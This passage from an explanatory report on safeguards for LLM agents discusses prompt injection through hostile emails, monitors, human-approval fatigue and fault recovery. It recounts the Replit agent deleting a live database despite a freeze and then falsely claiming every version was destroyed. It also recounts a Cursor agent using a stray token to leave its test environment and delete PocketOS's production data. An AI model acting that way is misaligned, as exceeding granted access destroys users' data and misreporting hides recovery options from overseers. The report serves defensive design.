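Whether a company can manage all this depends on how many services and tools are involved. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of connected services may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The billing agent has four tools, and only two have side effects, so a few rules that a person could read in a minute would cover most of the danger.

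### People who approve without reading

Several of these systems ask a person when the rules don't settle a question, which can work well if the questions are rare. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. No attacks succeeded with human review, but Progent assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness, so that result is close to a best case.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even a careful person can miss an attack that doesn't show on the screen, such as data hidden in invisible characters.

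Repeated requests make a wrong approval more likely. If a clerk wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, an agent controlled by an attacker has a 92% chance of getting at least one approval in 50 requests. If the harness allows only two requests per email, the chance is about 10%.

Aljumaily and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. With human review but no monitor, a compromised model that kept making requests always managed to do severe harm. When the harness allowed only one request per run, the model did severe harm in 17% of runs. With the strictest monitor, it never did severe harm, and human review reduced the remaining harm by 62%. The researchers chose how quickly their simulated reviewer got tired, so these figures don't measure how real reviewers perform.

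Review is therefore most useful for decisions that a monitor can't make, such as whether an unusual refund is fair. Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk, so that reading public data needs no approval while a wire transfer always does. The billing company could let the monitor handle ordinary charges and send a clerk only the refunds above a set amount. The clerk should see the card, the amount and the original payment from the company's records, because the agent's summary could repeat the attacker's false claims.

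## Combining the mechanisms in one working system

A complete billing agent needs several of these mechanisms at once, because each handles only some kinds of trouble. Suppose the company builds its agent from these parts:

- The model has training against injected instructions. It reads each email and chooses the tool calls.
- The harness logs every step and gives each charge one idempotency key, which it stores where a rollback can't erase it.
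- Before a charge, ordinary code compares the invoice amount with any amount in the customer's email, and a mismatch stops the charge.
- A monitor allows a charge only for an open invoice that belongs to the verified sender, only for the amount in the accounts system, and only up to a set ceiling. Confirmations follow a fixed template and go to the address on file.
- A clerk handles whatever the other parts can't settle, and only the clerk can issue refunds.

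The comparison relies on an email that an attacker may have written, but this doesn't put money at risk, because a false amount can only stop a charge, not start or enlarge one.

### Three runs

In the first run, the payment service charges Maria 180 dollars, but its reply gets lost. The harness sends the request again with the same key, and the service returns the saved receipt. The error never reaches the model. If the service stays unreachable for a day, the harness stops retrying because the service may delete the key after that. The clerk then looks up the charge.

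In the second run, the accounts system omits Maria's discount and returns 200 dollars. The monitor would allow the charge, since the invoice is hers and the amount comes from the accounts system. The key would prevent a duplicate charge but wouldn't correct the amount. The comparison catches the error if her email mentions 180 dollars. If it mentions no amount, she pays 200, and the agent reports success in its closing note.

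In the third run, a stranger sends an email disguised as a new company procedure, asking for Maria's billing details. The model will probably ignore it. If it obeys, the monitor blocks any charge to her card, and the confirmation can't go to the stranger's address. An attacker who has broken into Maria's mailbox would pass the sender check but could only make the agent pay her bills.

| | Lost payment reply | Wrong amount from the accounts system | Malicious email |
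|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | The key rules out a second charge | Nothing in the agent | Trained resistance, most of the time |
| Detects the problem | The harness sees a timeout | The comparison, if the email mentions an amount | The monitor, when the model requests a forbidden action |
| Contains the harm | The harness stops after a day | The ceiling on charges | The monitor's limits on invoices and recipients |
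| Repairs the damage | The saved receipt lets the run continue | The clerk refunds 20 dollars | The clerk refunds a charge, but nobody can recall leaked data |

### When safeguards get in each other's way

Retries help with the lost reply, but they can also help the attacker. Resending an identical charge request gives the attacker no new attempt because it doesn't involve the model, but rerunning the model with the email still in the context does. *ToolHazard* (2026) tested six ways of presenting hostile text to agents, and their success rates against GPT-5 ranged from 1.2% to 59%. If attempts were independent, one run and three reruns would raise the lowest rate to about 5% and the highest to about 97%. The company should therefore cap how often the harness reruns the model, and end the run whenever the monitor blocks a charge.

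A tight cap means that more runs fail after ordinary faults, unless the harness chooses each attempt well. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a harness that matches the remedy to the fault. It waits and retries after a timeout, rewrites arguments that a tool has rejected, and fetches fresh data when the old data is out of date. On 100 invented tasks with injected faults, it completed 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for a harness that only retried and 93.8% for one that started over with a new plan. The gap was widest when the harness had only one recovery attempt:

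| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the remedy to the fault | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Start over with a new plan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

Two well-chosen attempts did better than three plain retries, so a company can lower the cap without losing much.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The same two researchers wrote the tasks, the faults and the remedies, and they used a fixed program in place of the model. The tools only looked things up or calculated, so a retry could do no harm. In a small test with a live model, all three methods succeeded in all 30 of their runs, so the results don't show which is better.

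In their tests, adding a verifier, which examines the result before the agent returns it, raised the average number of calls per task from 2.3 to 3.3. When faults produced an error signal, the harness completed 99.3% of runs with or without the verifier. When tools returned plausible wrong values, the verifier cut undetected wrong answers from 17.6% to zero. But it checked results against the tasks' own success criteria, which is close to having an answer key. The billing agent has no answer key, so its checks will miss some errors. They are most useful where a wrong value could pass unnoticed, such as just before a charge.

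Stopping an unclear action protects Maria's money but leaves her invoice unpaid. Suppose *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *L* is the cost if it is, and *D* is the cost of having the clerk look at it. Asking the clerk is worthwhile if

*p* · *L* > *D*

If a wrong charge costs the company 40 dollars in refunds and complaints, and the clerk's time costs 2 dollars, the agent should ask whenever the probability *p* of a wrong charge is above 5%. A duplicate confirmation might cost ten cents, so the agent should never ask about one. The formula works only for accidents, which happen at some rate, so the company needs fixed limits for attacks.

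The formula also assumes that the clerk reads each request carefully, which becomes less likely as requests become more frequent. If three checks each wrongly stop 1% of sound requests, the clerk at a company with 1,000 emails a day will get about 30 false alarms a day. If one email a day is wrong, the clerk will approve about 30 requests for each one that deserves refusal, and may stop reading closely. The company can send the clerk fewer requests by letting software settle whatever it can. For example, a lost payment reply shouldn't reach the clerk while the original key still works.

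### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building with it. SaaStr reported the loss of 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Nobody had attacked the agent. Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze", and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

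The reason the agent deleted the data is less clear. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked". A model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

The conditions that allowed the deletion are better established. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr writes that Replit's design offered no way to enforce it.

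The agent then made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin eventually got the data back.

Giving the agent access only to a separate test database would have prevented the loss. So would a monitor that refused every change the model requested during a freeze. Rollback could repair the damage, but only once a person knew it was available, so people need to learn their recovery options from a source other than the agent.

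Most of the other mechanisms would have made no difference. An idempotency key would only have kept the deletion from running twice. Training against injected instructions doesn't help when all the instructions come from the user. A vote among several copies of the agent might have stopped the command if most of them had chosen something else, but we can't tell from one run whether they would have.

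Replit soon began to separate development databases from live ones, and announced a one-click restore and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now edits only the development database, but changes to its structure, including deleted tables, reach the live database when the application is published. Live data can therefore still be lost if the person publishing doesn't notice that a table was deleted.

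### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment and found that its credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
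3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete data.
4. It sent one request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone.

Written rules failed here too. The agent had a rule not to run destructive commands in Git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Even a monitor that enforced this rule word for word would have let the deletion through, because the request went to Railway, not Git. A monitor that blocked everything its policy didn't cover would have stopped the deletion, provided the request had to pass through it.

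Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular tasks. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were deleted with the volume, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable. Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reports.

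In the meantime, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Some newer customers were missing from it, but Stripe was still billing them. The billing company would face the same mismatch if it restored an old copy of its accounts, so it should compare the copy with the payment service's records before the agent resumes work.

PocketOS also shows a limit of Replit's main remedy, which was to separate the test environment from the live system. The PocketOS agent was already working in a test environment and used a stray token to get out of it. Separation works only if the agent can't find credentials for the live system.

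Railway's own remedy works even when the agent can reach the live system. Customers could already undo deletions made on its website within 48 hours, and Railway (2026) extended this to deletions requested by programs. Delaying permanent deletion limits the harm from both mistaken agents and attackers, as long as somebody notices in time. The billing company could hold refunds for a day for the same reason, though honest customers would wait longer for their money.

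Two incidents can't show how often agents obey a written instruction, because nobody reports the runs in which they do. Reports of such incidents continue, however. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described the reported loss of a Swedish reality show's final cut.

### Changing the agent or its controls

In both incidents, the harm depended on what the model did and what the surrounding systems allowed. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tried to separate these two influences by experiment. They built a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water and haul ore. A central ledger checks every attempted action against the true state of the settlement and either accepts it or refuses it with a reason. The ledger has roughly the same function as the billing company's monitor and log.

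In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the ledger fixed and changed the inhabitants, which were normally simple rule-based programs. They removed parts of the programs, shut them down in the middle of a task, replaced them with a DeepSeek model, and gave them false information. They had chosen five properties to watch:

- The settlement has a single accepted history.
- The ledger gives a reason for every refusal.
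- An inhabitant can recover its duties from the ledger alone.
- The ledger never accepts the same work twice.
- The ledger never accepts a false claim that a duty is done.

All five properties held in every run. After a shutdown, the restarted programs recovered their duties from the ledger and repeated no accepted work. The last property had an easier test than the others because the ledger never had a false claim to reject. All 2,581 of the DeepSeek model's claims to have finished a duty were true.

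The false information concerned a batch of ore that didn't exist. Programs that trusted the source tried to act on it about 900 times per simulated week, and the ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts. Programs that distrusted the source made none. Outside controls can therefore keep a false belief from changing the records, but they can't stop an agent from wasting time trying to act on it.

An LLM agent would probably waste less time than the rule-based programs, which could not react to a refusal. They tried about 41 times per run to use something another worker had reserved, while the DeepSeek model gave up after one to three attempts.

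In another set of experiments, the researchers kept the same inhabitants but changed how a tribunal weighed evidence about sabotage in the mine. One rule used a record of each warning sign's earlier readings, so that the tribunal looked more closely when a reading had jumped overnight. Adding this rule cut false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts.

The researchers then erased some of these records. When half or more were missing, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 in 102 verdicts. The tribunal still reached as many verdicts as before, and one indicator of its health improved. Because a control can break without any visible sign, the billing company should regularly test its monitor with charges that the monitor ought to refuse.

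Marsden and colleagues respond to the objection that the ledger kept its properties because they had designed it to. They say that databases are also designed to stay consistent, and that the interesting question is whether they do so under strain. This is a fair answer for the four properties that the experiments tested under strain. But the study covers one invented world, with three runs for most conditions, and the researchers never changed the inhabitants and the ledger together. They also didn't test a capable agent that was looking for a way around the ledger, as Cursor found a way around PocketOS's test environment.

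### Testing faults and attacks together

Marsden and colleagues tested shutdowns and false information in separate runs, and Suresh Babu and Agrawal did not test attacks. No published benchmark seems to combine accidental faults with attacks in the same runs.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) comes closest to combining the mechanisms in one system. The program checks whether an agent may take an action, then tracks the action until its outcome is certain. It allows a second attempt only after establishing that the first had no effect and can no longer have one. In a test where the attacker fully controlled the model, the program blocked all 44 attacks and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. Four other tests covered completed, interrupted and uncertain actions. The program is a small prototype tested on simulated services, and the attacks and interruptions appear to have been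 tested separately.

A combined test of the billing agent would need four conditions: normal runs, runs with a lost payment reply, runs with a hostile email, and runs with both. If the agent did worse with both than the separate results would predict, the company would know that recovery and security were interfering with each other. Zheng and colleagues describe such interference in their example of the double payment to Bob. Bob's service sent no hostile instruction, so a prompt injection test would miss the attack, and a test with randomly timed crashes would rarely hit the moment he chose.
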